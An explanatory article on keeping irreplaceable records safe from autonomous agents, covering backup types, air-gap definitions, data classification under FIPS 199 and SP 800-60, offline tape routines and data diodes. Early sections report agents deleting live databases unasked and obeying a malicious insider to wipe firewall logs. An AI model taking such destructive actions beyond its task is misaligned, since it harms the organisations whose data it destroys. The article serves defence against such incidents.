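# Keeping irreplaceable records out of the reach of autonomous agents: data classification and air-gapped storage

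## Agents, copies of data and what counts as an air gap

Organisations keep copies of their records to protect against failed disks, fires, human mistakes and ransomware, which is malicious software that encrypts data so that its operators can demand payment for the key. AI systems are now a danger too, because companies give them passwords and keys to business data, and some of these systems have deleted live databases that nobody asked them to delete. The damage is worst for irreplaceable records, which nobody could rebuild from another source at an acceptable cost if every copy were gone. An organisation can try to protect these records by physically disconnecting a copy so that no command reaches it, by keeping copies online in storage that blocks deletion before a set date, or by leaving the data where it is and limiting what the AI system may do. Comparing these options requires a few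 terms, including "air gap", which specialists define differently.

### How an agent comes to delete something

An agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, without a person approving each step. The model on its own only produces text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists what surrounds the model: external tools, data sources, memory, planning workflows, and privileges to act on other systems. Typically the model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to choose its next step.

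Other systems carry out the command only if it comes with a credential, which is a password, key or token that the system accepts as proof of the right to act. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007; RFC 4949) separates two checks. Authentication verifies a claim about who or what is making the request. The requester presents an identifier, then evidence to support it. Authorization is approval to use a resource, perhaps only in one way, such as reading. Neither check covers the reason for the request. An engineer retiring an old database and an agent that has misread its task can send identical requests, and the storage system will carry out both.

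Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes this from the storage provider's side. Abdelwahab writes for Railway, a hosting company. In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database that PocketOS, a customer, kept on Railway's platform. The agent's request carried a valid token, and Railway's API processed it as it would have processed a request from a person's command line or an automated deployment script.

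An agent acts with its own permissions, regardless of who instructs it. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

The damage a credential can do depends on which interface it opens. A program with a database password can delete rows and tables. A program with access to the control plane, the interface through which administrators create, configure and delete storage, can delete the whole virtual disk under the database and may also be able to cancel the backup schedule. The Railway command named a storage volume, so it was a control-plane command. In *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure*, a draft from the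 US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Chandramouli and Hibbard (2026) recommend separating backup and replication settings from the systems that use the data, so that servers and clients cannot change how their own data is protected. An agent that holds only a server's credentials could then destroy that server's data but not turn off its backups.

### What happens to each kind of copy

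People use "backup" loosely for any second copy. The differences matter once somebody deletes or corrupts the original.

A replica is a copy that the storage system keeps updated to match the original. Synchronous replication sends each change to the second site in real time, while asynchronous replication sends it after a delay that the organisation chooses. Both protect well against a fire in one building. They give almost no protection against deletion, because the system copies the deletion to the replica too. With asynchronous replication, someone who notices the deletion before the delay ends could still stop the copying.

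A snapshot preserves data as it stood at one moment. To save space, it stores only the portions that differ from a base, which is usually the live data. If an agent garbles a table at noon, combining an eleven o'clock snapshot with the intact base restores the table quickly. But if the agent deletes the whole volume, the base is lost too, and Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that snapshots are often unusable without it.

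A backup goes onto separate storage devices at intervals, and some of those devices may be offline. A full backup works without the original, so it survives the original's deletion, provided that the credential used to delete the original does not also open the backup store. Many backups are incremental, though. They hold only what changed since a full baseline copy, and nobody can restore them without that baseline. Corruption is harder to handle than deletion because it can go unnoticed. Each new backup then copies the damaged data, and eventually the clean versions expire. For recovery from attacks, Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore want separate backups that organisations keep for much longer than usual and that do not depend on production data.

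Shirey defines an archive, by contrast, as a collection of data stored for a relatively long time, for historical reasons or to support things like audits. The glossary's example is a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity behind a digital signature. Someone may need to check a signature many years after the signing, when the authority may no longer be operating, so the authority has to arrange long-term storage of the information needed to check it. Deleting a record from the live system leaves the archived copy in place. Often that deletion is routine housekeeping, and the archive then holds the only copy. Such an archive needs its own backups and is likely to hold irreplaceable records.

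### How much loss, and how long a wait

An organisation sets two targets for recovering data from its copies. The recovery point objective is the maximum amount of recent work, measured in time, that it accepts losing. The recovery time objective is the longest it accepts waiting for its data to be restored.

For example, a clinic might back up its records every midnight. If an agent deletes the database at 15:00, the clinic loses fifteen hours of entries. Staff take six hours to restore the midnight backup, and the system reopens at 21:00. The data loss would be within a recovery point objective of 24 hours, but the downtime would exceed a recovery time objective of four hours by two hours.

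The recovery point objective determines how often data must be copied. In Chandramouli and Hibbard's example, an organisation that can lose no more than five minutes of committed data needs a snapshot at least every five minutes. The recovery time objective covers everything the restoration depends on, including configuration files and encryption keys. An organisation can know whether that objective is realistic only by running a restore test, a trial recovery that shows whether the backup works and how long recovery takes.

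### The 3-2-1 rule

The usual advice is the 3-2-1 rule, which calls for at least three copies, on two devices, with one offsite. It guards against localised accidents, since no single fire or broken disk reaches every copy. In *Offline backups in an online world*, a 2019 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, James L recommends the rule but points out that it does not require any copy to be offline. The centre had seen ransomware encrypt connected USB and network drives along with the originals, and compromise connected cloud backups too.

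A company that keeps its live database in one data centre, a backup on a second device there, and another backup in a different city satisfies the 3-2-1 rule. But if all three copies are under one cloud account, a single control-plane token with enough scope can delete them all. Some versions of the rule prevent this by keeping a copy offline. For example, *Why backing up your data matters*, from the Northern Ireland Cyber Security Centre, recommends that the copy in the other location be offline.

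James L adds a separate offline rule that backups should be connected to live systems only when necessary, and never all at once. The post also counts cloud storage as offline if it denies connection requests whenever it is not in use, and rates this as highly as unplugging a drive. That seems fair for ransomware on an office computer, but it is less convincing against an agent with control-plane access, because whoever administers the setting that denies connections can reverse it.

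### What an air gap is

"Offline" is thus a loose word, but "air gap" has a stricter definition on paper. Shirey defines it as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection, and where any logical connection is not automated, so that data crosses only manually, under human control. Shirey's example is a person carrying a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room. CNSS (2015), the glossary of the US Committee on National Security Systems, repeats the definition word for word, and NIST's online glossary has used the same text.

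The second condition provides much of the protection, but it also takes the most effort to meet. Copying data across a true air gap every five minutes would require someone to cross the room 288 times a day.

In October 2022, Wilson, who works at Mozilla, questioned the definition in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a message to the network security mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set rules for the certificates that secure websites. The forum's members care about air gaps because a certificate authority's root key, from which trust in all its certificates derives, normally sits on an isolated machine. Wilson (2022) called the standard wording "antiquated" because it ruled out physical connections but did not mention wireless ones, and proposed three replacements. Two of them banned "electrical" as well as wireless connections. The simplest,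 Alternative C, kept the old text and added "or wirelessly".

Fuentes (2022), of the certificate company WISeKey, replied in the same thread that a ban on electrical connections was too strict, because even a machine normally kept unplugged would break the rule whenever staff powered it up to use the key. Inigo Barreira of Sectigo, another certificate company, backed Alternative C.

Josefowitz (2022), of the browser maker Opera, asked for a stricter standard, under which nobody could overcome an air gap without physical manipulation that leaves tangible evidence, such as a cable where there should be none or a switch in the wrong position. Josefowitz worried that people might think they could achieve "no wireless connection" at a merely logical level. A laptop with its wireless card switched off in software has no wireless connection for the moment, but a program with administrator rights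 could switch the card back on, and no one walking past would see a difference. Requiring physical manipulation looks like the most useful idea in the exchange for defending against agents, because they can change settings but mostly can't move cables.

The discussion also distinguished air-gapped equipment from equipment that is switched off. Wilson had asked whether equipment "powered off and locked in a safe" carried a different risk, and added in December 2022 that such equipment needs physical security too. The minutes of the CA/Browser Forum (2023) record a suggestion that root systems should be offline by default, and air-gapped whenever someone powers them on. The distinction also applies to backups. Unlike a tape in a safe, a running air-gapped machine executes software and could even host an agent.

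The CA/Browser Forum did not adopt Alternative C. Its *Latest Network and Certificate System Security Requirements* (2025) defines "Air-Gapped" as "Physically and logically separated, disconnected, and isolated from all other Systems". The definition doesn't mention physical evidence or wireless links, though "disconnected" presumably covers wireless. It also drops the older requirement that a person carry the data.

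The older definition with Wilson's amendment is more exact. Under it, two systems are air-gapped if they have no physical or wireless connection and data moves between them only by hand, under human control. The table applies both conditions to five common ways of storing a copy.

| Arrangement | No physical or wireless connection? | Data crosses only by hand? | Air gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape on a shelf | Yes | Yes, someone has to fetch and load it | Yes, while it stays on the shelf |
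| Tape in a robotic library | Only in part: the tape touches no drive, but the library is on the network | No, software can order the robot to load it | No |
| Vault that connects on a timer | Only in part: the link stays in place and its ports open on schedule | No, the transfer is automatic | No |
| Locked cloud store in a separate account | No | No | No |
| Snapshot beside the original | No | No | No |

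The four that fail offer very different levels of protection. A locked cloud store in a separate account may survive an agent that destroys everything in the main account, while a snapshot stored beside the original may be lost along with the volume it was taken from. The cloud store is protected by a lock that prevents deletion and by logical isolation, which means that accounts, permissions and network rules separate the storage while it stays connected. Calling the store an air gap does not help to decide whether this protection is enough for irreplaceable records.

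Vendors use "air gap" for more than physical isolation. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists physical, logical and cloud air gaps, but says the last two are less secure. Zerto, which sells backup software, defines the term in *Air Gap in Data Protection* as isolation "physically and/or logically". That definition would cover the cloud store and probably the timed vault. Huntress' *What is Air Gap Security?* goes further and includes "operational air gaps", which leave some connectivity in place and regulate the traffic with firewalls and monitoring.

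Official guidance also uses the term "air gap" loosely. In their guidance on setting one up, Chandramouli and Hibbard describe both strict versions, with full physical and network-level separation, and "less strict" technologies that keep the data ports shut except for a limited time to synchronise with the production system. They advise organisations to choose according to the value of the data and the capabilities of the adversary.

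## How organisations classify data by the consequences of loss or exposure

An organisation can follow NIST's advice to choose an air gap according to the value of the data only if someone has already worked out that value. Organisations usually classify their data, but by different criteria. Many rank it by the harm a leak would do, others by the harm of an outage, and fewer consider whether anyone could rebuild the data if every copy were lost. An organisation that relies on the wrong criterion may tightly restrict access to a memo that exists in forty copies while keeping its only copy of some research data next to the live database.

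### Rating the harm

NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004) sets out the method US federal agencies must use to classify most of their data. State governments and companies that run critical infrastructure can choose to use it too.

An agency first sorts its data into information types, such as medical, financial or investigative. For each type, officials then consider the loss of confidentiality (unauthorised disclosure), integrity (unauthorised modification or destruction) and availability (disrupted access or use).

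Officials rate the harm from each failure as low, moderate or high. Low means a limited effect, where the agency still performs its main functions but noticeably less well. Moderate means a serious effect, such as significant financial loss, or significant harm to people short of death or life-threatening injury. High means a severe or catastrophic effect, such as deaths or the loss of the agency's ability to perform at least one of its main functions.

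The result is a triple, which FIPS 199 calls the security category (SC):

SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

In one of NIST's examples, a law enforcement organisation rates its extremely sensitive investigative files high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability. In another, an organisation rates the public information on its web server "not applicable" for confidentiality and moderate for the other two. Only confidentiality can be "not applicable", since any data can be damaged or become unreachable.

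Volume I of NIST's SP 800-60, the companion guide to the standard, points out that the ratings measure the size of the harm and leave out its probability. Giving an agent write access to a database therefore doesn't change the database's rating, even though it may raise the risk considerably. Existing safeguards don't affect the rating either, so a database with excellent backups gets the same rating as one with none. This makes sense if the rating is meant for deciding what safeguards to buy.

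FIPS 199 counts destruction of data as a loss of integrity, but deleted data is also unavailable, so a deletion affects two of the standard's three ratings. Neither rating distinguishes between a permanent deletion and one that can be reversed by restoring a backup.

### From a dataset to a whole system

A computer system usually holds several information types. For each kind of failure, FIPS 199 gives the system the highest rating among those types, a rule known as the high-water mark.

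NIST illustrates this with a power plant that supplies a large military installation. Its control system holds live sensor data and routine administrative data:

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Not applicable | High | High |
| Administrative data | Low | Low | Low |
| System, by the high-water mark | Low | High | High |
| System, after review | Moderate | High | High |

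The last row differs from the one above it because the plant's managers decided that a leak of information about the control system itself would do more than limited harm. Under SP 800-60, the agency takes the highest of the three system ratings as the overall level, so the plant's system is high-impact. That level determines the starting set of security controls.

This is a reasonable way to decide how well to guard a machine that holds all the data. It is much less useful for deciding which data needs another copy, because the power plant's administrative data is now in a high-impact system even though losing it would barely matter. Someone planning backups needs each dataset's triple from before the high-water mark merged them.

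### Starting ratings, and a problem with them

SP 800-60 exists so that agencies don't have to rate everything from scratch. Its process has four steps: identify the information types, select a provisional rating for each, adjust the ratings to the agency's circumstances, and assign a category to the system. The provisional ratings for the second step come from the second volume, by Stine, Kissel and colleagues (2008), *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories*. A few of them are:

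| Information type | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation management, including payroll | Low | Low | Low |
| Accounting | Low | Moderate | Low |
| System development | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Contingency planning | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Personal identity and authentication | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

These ratings look odd beside a passage in Volume I, where NIST lists twelve kinds of database whose permanent loss "would be catastrophic for almost any agency". They include payroll, accounting, taxation and inventory control, and NIST adds that rebuilding them would be slow and expensive. FIPS 199 uses "catastrophic" only for high ratings. Yet in Volume II's table, ten of the twelve start with a low rating for availability, and the other two, contingency planning and continuity of operations, start at moderate. None of the twelve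 starts with a high rating for integrity either, although FIPS 199 counts the destruction of information as a loss of integrity.

The two volumes probably differ because they address different events. Stine and colleagues rate the availability of payroll data low because payroll work generally tolerates delay. That rating is reasonable for a system that goes down for two days and comes back, but it has little bearing on a payroll database that an agent has deleted along with its backups.

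Volume I lets an agency correct for this by raising a system's level when the system would be very costly to replace. It also suggests that the catastrophic loss of a large system may justify a high availability rating. But the correction comes at the last step, applies to the system as a whole, and happens only if somebody thinks of it, so an agency that simply copies the provisional ratings will miss it.

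NIST's page for FIPS 199 lists no version after February 2004, and the current edition of SP 800-60 dates from August 2008. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), an initial working draft of the next revision of SP 800-60, proposes a new list of information types and more attention to privacy, but deliberately omits the provisional ratings. The 2008 ratings therefore appear to be the latest that agencies have.

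### Labels that rank secrecy

Secrecy markings, which most people think of when they hear "classified data", are based only on the harm from exposure. In the US system, an official marks a document Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage its unauthorised disclosure could do to national security. FIPS 199 does not cover these documents, which it identifies by their need for "protection against unauthorized disclosure".

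Company labels mostly follow the same logic. A typical scheme has four levels. Anyone may read public data, any employee may read internal data, confidential data is limited to people who need it, and restricted data is limited to a short list of named people. Software can also enforce these labels on agents by blocking their access to files above a certain level.

The labels are useful for deciding who may read something, but they are a poor guide to how badly the organisation would miss it. A draft merger announcement may be restricted until its release, even though the lawyers, the bankers and both boards all have copies. A land registry's old survey maps may be public but exist in only one copy. NIST's web server example shows the same gap under the federal scheme. The server's contents would get the lowest company label, but they have moderate ratings for integrity and availability.

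A company that protects data in order of its labels will therefore protect the merger draft first, which is the wrong order if the danger is an agent that deletes data.

### Harm that grows with time

Business impact analysis starts from the work that depends on the data. An analyst lists the organisation's activities and asks the people who run each one what would happen if it stopped for an hour, a day, a week or a month. A hospital laboratory might manage for an hour by phoning urgent results to the wards. By the evening the backlog would delay operations, and by the next day the hospital would have to send samples elsewhere.

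At some point in an outage the harm becomes unacceptable, and the recovery time objective must be shorter than that. The analyst can use the same interviews to find out how many hours of lost entries staff could retype, which helps to set the recovery point objective. The analyst then traces each activity to the systems and data it uses.

NIST suggests using the analysis to check FIPS 199 ratings. If a system is rated moderate but its owner needs it restored within four to eight hours, the rating leaves out something about the system.

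Archivists classify records in a similar way. Georgia Archives' *Essential Records* (2024), a set of course handouts for government staff, sorts records by how soon people would need them after a disaster. Emergency plans and utility maps are needed within 1 to 12 hours, deeds and medical records are needed within 12 to 72 hours, and historical documents and photographs can wait longer. According to the handouts, more records become essential as the disruption goes on.

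That ordering is worth reconsidering, because the historical photographs at the bottom of the list are probably the hardest items to replace. Utility maps are urgent, but the utility company may well have its own. Business impact analysis also neglects how hard data is to replace, because it normally treats outages as temporary. Data that nobody needs this month gets a low priority, and the analyst has no particular reason to ask what would happen if it were lost permanently.

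### Essential-records programmes

The eCFR's *Managing Vital Records* (2009), part 1223 of title 36 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires each federal agency to identify the records it could not do without in an emergency and make sure they survive.

Federal rules on essential records cover two classes. Emergency operating records are those an agency needs to keep functioning or restart, such as emergency plans, orders of succession and staffing assignments. Legal and financial rights records protect the rights of the government and of the people its work affects, and include social security, retirement and payroll records. Payroll records are therefore essential under these rules, even though payroll has low provisional ratings under SP 800-60.

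The term "vital records" has caused some confusion because in most state archives it means birth certificates and marriage licences. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, state archivists asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency to change the term, and it adopted "essential records". The National Archives uses the new term in its *Essential Records Guide* (2018) and on its web page *Essential Records Information*, but the regulation still used "vital records" in July 2026.

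An agency that decides to duplicate its essential records must store the copies far enough away that one emergency can't affect both sets. The National Archives' rules also call for access to emergency operating records within 12 hours of an agency activating its continuity plan, but allow longer for rights records. If a record belongs to both classes, the stricter requirement applies.

The National Archives advises agencies to be cautious about calling records essential, because each one takes staff time to maintain. It expects only a small number of record series to qualify at most agencies. Georgia Archives says essential records typically make up less than five percent of all government records.

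These programmes come closer than FIPS 199 to identifying what an organisation must not lose, but two of their rules are poorly suited to deletion by an agent. Under the regulation, only the most recent and complete source of the information counts as a vital record, and agencies periodically replace old copies with new ones. This works well against fire, but if an agent has corrupted the live data without anyone noticing, the next update replaces a good copy with a bad one, and the rules allow the agency to destroy the good copy as obsolete.

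Under the other rule, a record is essential only if it helps in an emergency or protects somebody's rights. The raw data from a finished scientific study might do neither, so an agency could leave it off the inventory and still comply with the regulation.

### Who else has it, and what would rebuilding it cost?

Organisations need to assess separately whether a record can be replaced. Georgia Archives comes close to this by treating "would require massive resources to reconstruct" as a separate ground for calling a record essential, with tax records and the data behind digital maps as examples. The National Archives likewise tells agencies to review at least once a year how difficult their records would be to reconstruct.

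An organisation should first establish who else holds the record. Copies that one credential can delete should count as a single copy. A copy held by an outsider is better, but the organisation needs to know what it contains. A journal may hold the averages from a study without the measurements. A bank may hold a record of each salary payment without the hours and deductions behind it, and will probably delete even that after some years. A record can therefore become irreplaceable when the last outside holder deletes its copy, even if the organisation's own copy hasn't changed.

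If nobody else has the record, staff can only replace it by producing it again. They can rerun a calculation if they still have its inputs, or pay to survey a piece of land again. They cannot repeat an observation of something that has since changed, such as a river in flood or a tumour before treatment. Records of past events therefore tend to be irreplaceable, as do signed originals whose value lies in having been made at the time.

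In 1973 a fire at a federal records centre in St. Louis destroyed about 16 to 18 million military personnel files. According to the National Archives, the files had no duplicates, microfilm copies or index. A scheme based on secrecy or urgency would have given most of them an unremarkable rating, because they were old service records of people who had left the armed forces. They mattered because veterans needed them to prove their service and there was no other set.

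The records that justify serious expense to protect are both irreplaceable and critical. A record is critical if its loss, alteration or exposure would do severe harm. The only surviving copy of a hospital canteen's menu from 1994 is irreplaceable, but it does not justify that expense because losing it would do little harm.

### Loss and exposure call for opposite measures

Danger of loss calls for an extra copy out of reach. Danger of exposure calls for no readable copy within reach.

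An offline copy protects data against loss but not exposure. The two are easy to confuse because locking data away seems to prevent both. Suppose a company copies its customer database onto a tape and locks the tape away. An agent can no longer destroy the data by deleting the live database, but it can still leak the data as easily as before, because the tape doesn't change what the agent can read. To prevent the leak, the company would have to block the agent's access to the live copy, remove the sensitive fields from it, or encrypt it and keep the key somewhere else.

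Protecting data against loss can also conflict with protecting it against exposure. Every extra copy is one more thing that someone might steal. Deleting old customer data protects it very well against leaks, but the company can't get it back if someone later needs it. Encrypting a backup tape reduces the conflict because a thief can't read it, but the company then has to avoid leaking or losing the key.

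An organisation can't keep operational data entirely offline, because daily work depends on reading and changing it. A hospital can store a copy of its patient records in a vault, but doctors still need access to a live version. The offline copy protects against loss, while the organisation has to manage exposure by controlling who and what can read the live version.

Extra copies protect against loss but not exposure, and they protect against alteration only if they were made before the change. NIST warns that an undetected loss of integrity can be catastrophic for many types of information, and that the worst harm usually comes when somebody acts on the altered data or passes it on.

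### Six datasets in one hospital group

The table applies the questions to an invented hospital group's datasets, which a single label would lump together. The group once took part in a clinical trial of a cancer drug and holds the only copies of the original scans. The source code is for the group's appointment application, and a dozen developers have full copies on their laptops. The first three ratings use the FIPS 199 scale.

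| Dataset | Harm if exposed | Harm if altered or destroyed | Harm from an outage | Could anyone rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment bookings | Moderate | Moderate | High | Mostly, from letters, reminders and referrals |
| Patient histories | High | High | High | Only in part, from family doctors and outside laboratories |
| Original trial scans | Moderate | High | Low | No |
| Application source code | Low | Moderate | Low | Yes, from any developer's copy |
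| Payroll | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Yes, with weeks of work |
| Key that decrypts the backups | High | High | High | No |

The bookings are rated high for outages because clinics across the group would stop running properly within a day. But they are fairly replaceable, because patients have appointment letters, referring doctors know whom they referred, and last month's bookings hardly matter. They are rated moderate for exposure because a booking at a cancer or fertility clinic reveals a good deal about a person.

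Patient histories rate high on every measure. A missing allergy record can kill a patient, and exposure can also endanger them, for instance if a violent former partner learns their new address. The group could recover fragments of a history from outside, such as test results and letters to family doctors, but not a nurse's notes from a night in 2019.

The trial scans are the evidence if a regulator ever questions the trial's results, and no one can take them again because the tumours have been treated or the patients have died. Yet they would rank near the bottom of a business impact analysis and look unimportant by most of the usual measures. Nobody has opened them for months, a week's outage would go unnoticed, and study codes have replaced the participants' names. I expect many real organisations hold similar data that is no longer in active use or being added to, but can't be recreated.

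The source code matches the provisional SP 800-60 ratings for system development. Losing the central copy would inconvenience the group for an afternoon. Payroll is provisionally rated low for confidentiality, integrity and availability, but those ratings need to be raised. The file contains bank details and home addresses, and Stine and colleagues note that payroll errors affecting much of a workforce can lead to work stoppages, which matter more where an interruption can endanger lives. The group could get most of what it would need to rebuild the file from employees, the bank and the tax authority.

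The key that encrypts the backups is the hardest case. It is a short string of characters that the group seldom uses, but anyone who has it and a copy of the backups can read everything in them. If every copy of the key is lost, the backups become unreadable. As long as the live data survives, the group can make new backups with a new key and lose only the history held in the old ones. If an agent destroys the live data and every copy of the key, the group loses everything that existed only in the live data and the backups. The group therefore needs to keep an extra copy of the key where agents can't reach it, and no readable copy where they can.

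If all six datasets shared one system, that system would rate high on all three counts under the high-water mark. The rating would be correct, but it would not help the group distinguish the scans from the source code.

### Where classification goes wrong

NIST warns that an agency with wrong ratings will either waste money on over-protection or leave important operations exposed, and that such mistakes compound across a large organisation. Marking nearly everything restricted also makes the label useless for finding the few records that need special treatment.

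Some errors come from treating the provisional ratings as final. Stine and colleagues describe them as only the first step and say that auditors should not use them as a definitive checklist. Errors also come from the choice of categories, because very broad information types produce ratings too general to use and very narrow ones produce a catalogue that nobody can keep up to date.

Ratings also become outdated. NIST tells agencies to review them at least every three years, or sooner if the system or the work it supports changes significantly. Connecting an agent to a system seems like a good reason for an early review. The harm from losing any one dataset stays the same, but the agent may be able to combine datasets that used to be separate, and NIST points out that harmless pieces of information can become sensitive when combined.

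Automated labelling can reduce the work of classifying data, but mainly for the consequences of exposure. Software can recognise a card number or a diagnosis in a file's text, but it can't determine from the contents whether the data could be replaced. The trial scans would be the same files whether the hospital group held the only set or the drug company had another, so someone who knows the data's history has to judge whether they are replaceable.

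Credentials are especially easy to miss. Classification schemes usually start from business information that has an owner. The finance director, for example, answers for the accounts, and the medical director for the patient histories. A token that lets a script create storage volumes has no such owner. An engineer makes it in a minute and pastes it into a configuration file, which may have no label for the token to inherit.

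The official guidance on how to rate credentials is clear, but a reader could miss it because it is in footnotes. A footnote in FIPS 199 requires agencies to protect password files and key management information at the level of the most critical or sensitive user data in the system. The second volume of SP 800-60 lists password files under "IT infrastructure maintenance", which has provisional ratings of low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. According to a footnote there, however, their confidentiality may need the highest rating of any information the system processes.

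A rating based only on the data a system holds can be too low for a credential that also opens other systems. NIST gives the example of access control information for a system that holds only low-impact data. If that system could give access to others over a network, the agency has to consider the sensitivity of everything reachable that way. By the same reasoning, a token that can delete storage volumes should be rated as highly as the most valuable volume it can delete, including any that hold backups.

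## The case for physical disconnection

An organisation can rate its most powerful token correctly and still lose everything the token can delete. Supporters of physical disconnection want at least one copy that no token can delete. A storage system deletes data when it receives a request with a credential it accepts. A tape on a shelf cannot receive requests, so neither an agent, a thief nor the head of IT can delete its data by sending a command, whatever permissions they hold.

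The *#StopRansomware Guide*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners including the FBI and the National Security Agency, recommends offline, encrypted backups of critical data because many kinds of ransomware look for backups within reach and delete or encrypt them to force the victim to pay. The guide also mentions cloud storage that blocks deletion, but advises using it "with caution".

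The shipping company Maersk lost most of its computers to the NotPetya malware in 2017. Its security chief, Andy Powell, told a London conference that "there is no such thing as online backup any more," according to Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*. In Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*, Adam Banks, then in charge of the company's technology, argued that a company has to assume malware will hit anything attached to its network, so an online copy can't count as a safe backup.

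Physical disconnection requires less to be right in advance than permissions or software locks do. Permissions work only if someone has foreseen the dangerous command and withheld it, and a software lock works only if someone has switched it on and the software has no serious bugs. A tape in a cupboard doesn't depend on any of these conditions. *Comments on the Upcoming NIST Special Publication 1800-25A*, from Owl Cyber Defense, a company that sells isolation hardware, applies this argument to attackers who spend months inside a network collecting credentials. These attackers are in effect insiders, but they still can't damage an offline backup without physical access to it.

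Physical disconnection protects a copy only while the copy stays disconnected, and staff have to connect it at some point to write to it. The protection therefore depends largely on the routine staff follow when handling the copy.

### An offline backup, step by step

If the hospital group with the irreplaceable trial scans decides to keep a copy on tape, its staff must first choose what to copy. *Protecting Data from Ransomware and Other Data Loss Events*, a guide from NIST's NCCoE for companies that run other firms' IT, bases the choice of protection on the data's business value. In its summary of the centre's advice, the trade publication MSSP Alert lists encryption keys and other credentials among the things to copy. CISA also recommends copying what an organisation would need to rebuild its systems, such as software installers and server templates, and keeping a paper copy of the incident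 response plan.

Staff then connect a tape drive and copy the data. A full copy is safer here than a chain of incremental ones. Google's chapter *Data Integrity* describes a hypothetical service with a three-year-old full backup and daily incremental backups since. Restoring it would require more than 1,000 backups, any of which could fail.

To verify the copy, software calculates a checksum for each file, which is a short string that depends on every bit of the contents. It then reads the file back from the tape, repeats the calculation and compares the results. A match means the copy is the same as the original, but if an agent garbled a scan last week, both are garbled. Finished scans should never change, so the group can also check for such damage by comparing this year's checksums with a list from the end of the trial.

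Encryption keeps the scans private if someone steals the tape, but the key should not travel with the tape. Backup software often encrypts data as it writes. When it does, the checksum test has to decrypt the data it reads back, which also proves that the key works.

Someone then ejects the tape and removes it from the drive. This step breaks the connection, but it is easy to put off. A tape left in the drive over the weekend is still a connected copy, like one in a robotic library.

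A custody log lists what each tape holds, its checksums, who took it, when, and where it went. The log also needs an offline copy. Maersk's backups were still usable after the 2017 attack, but the index to them was on an infected server, according to Banks's account in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. Google could still use its records in March 2012, after a faulty deletion program removed about 600,000 audio tracks from its music service. The backup system produced a list of 5,337 tapes to fetch from offsite storage. A vendor left 1,862 of them out of the delivery, and Google sent trucks back for them.

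The tape then goes to a vault at another site. Google's engineers advise checking whether the vault is open 24 hours a day, because an emergency may happen outside office hours.

James L's rule is that an organisation should never connect all its backups at once. Rotation, which means connecting several sets of tapes in turn, follows from this rule. Banks said that companies with their own hardware can protect their backups by disconnecting them in a weekly rotation.

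The number of sets limits how late an organisation can discover damage and still have a clean copy. If the hospital group overwrites three sets in turn, one a week, the last clean copy disappears three weeks after an agent corrupts the scans. Google's faulty program first ran on 6 February 2012, and the company learned of the missing music from a user on 6 March. A three-week rotation would have been too short, so some sets need to stay out of the rotation for much longer. Even a long rotation wouldn't have saved everything, because the program had deleted about 161,000 of the tracks before anyone backed them up. Google replaced most of those from the store's own copies and prompted users' computers to upload the rest again.

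Restore tests should run on a machine with no link to the live network, or the test will expose the tape. Google's engineers trust only a complete trial restore, which also shows whether there are enough machines for the job. Google automated its restore testing, according to slides from a talk at QCon New York. A hospital with tapes on a shelf can't do that, because someone has to fetch them, but it can test a sample every few months. In Google's 2012 recovery, 17 tapes turned out to be bad, but Google had written the data with enough redundancy to reconstruct their contents. A smaller organisation could get similar protection by writing each irreplaceable record to two tapes.

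Tapes wear out, and the drives that read them go out of production. Before retiring a tape, staff copy its contents to a new one and verify the new copy. They can then destroy the old tape or, if it is encrypted, every copy of its key. A Hacker News discussion between fishnchips and wglb about Google's tape backups describes giving each user's data its own key, so that destroying one key makes only that user's data unreadable.

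### A one-way link into the vault

Some organisations want fresher copies in the vault than weekly tape deliveries allow. They can use a data diode, which is hardware that lets data in over a cable and nothing back out. A typical design has an optical fibre with a light source at the sending end and a light sensor at the receiving end. The sensor can't emit light, so no password or setting can make it transmit.

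Ordinary file transfers fail on a one-way link because they rely on the receiver to confirm what has arrived, so that the sender can resend anything missing. *Data Diode and Unidirectional Gateways*, from the manufacturer Waterfall Security, explains that a plain diode can therefore use only protocols that don't wait for a reply. A unidirectional gateway, as defined in NIST's *unidirectional gateway*, gets round this by adding software to the one-way hardware. Software on the sending side can give the live system the replies it needs, while software on the receiving side builds a copy of the database. The sender still gets no confirmation that the copy arrived intact, so someone at the vault has to check it and report by another route, such as the telephone.

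Governments use diodes mainly to keep out intruders and prevent leaks of secrets. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026), one-way flow makes it harder for attackers to break in and take data out over the same path. The directorate calls for independently evaluated diodes, with a stricter evaluation when they connect a SECRET or TOP SECRET network.

The diode alone doesn't protect a backup from deletion. An agent on the live network can't see what the vault contains or hold an ordinary login session with it, since that needs replies, but whatever the agent sends will reach the vault. If the vault's software replaces yesterday's copy with today's, a corrupted database can overwrite a good one. If the software also processes deletion messages to keep its copy matching the original, records deleted from the original will be deleted from the backup too. The vault therefore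 has to store each new copy beside the old ones and ignore any outside instruction to remove them.

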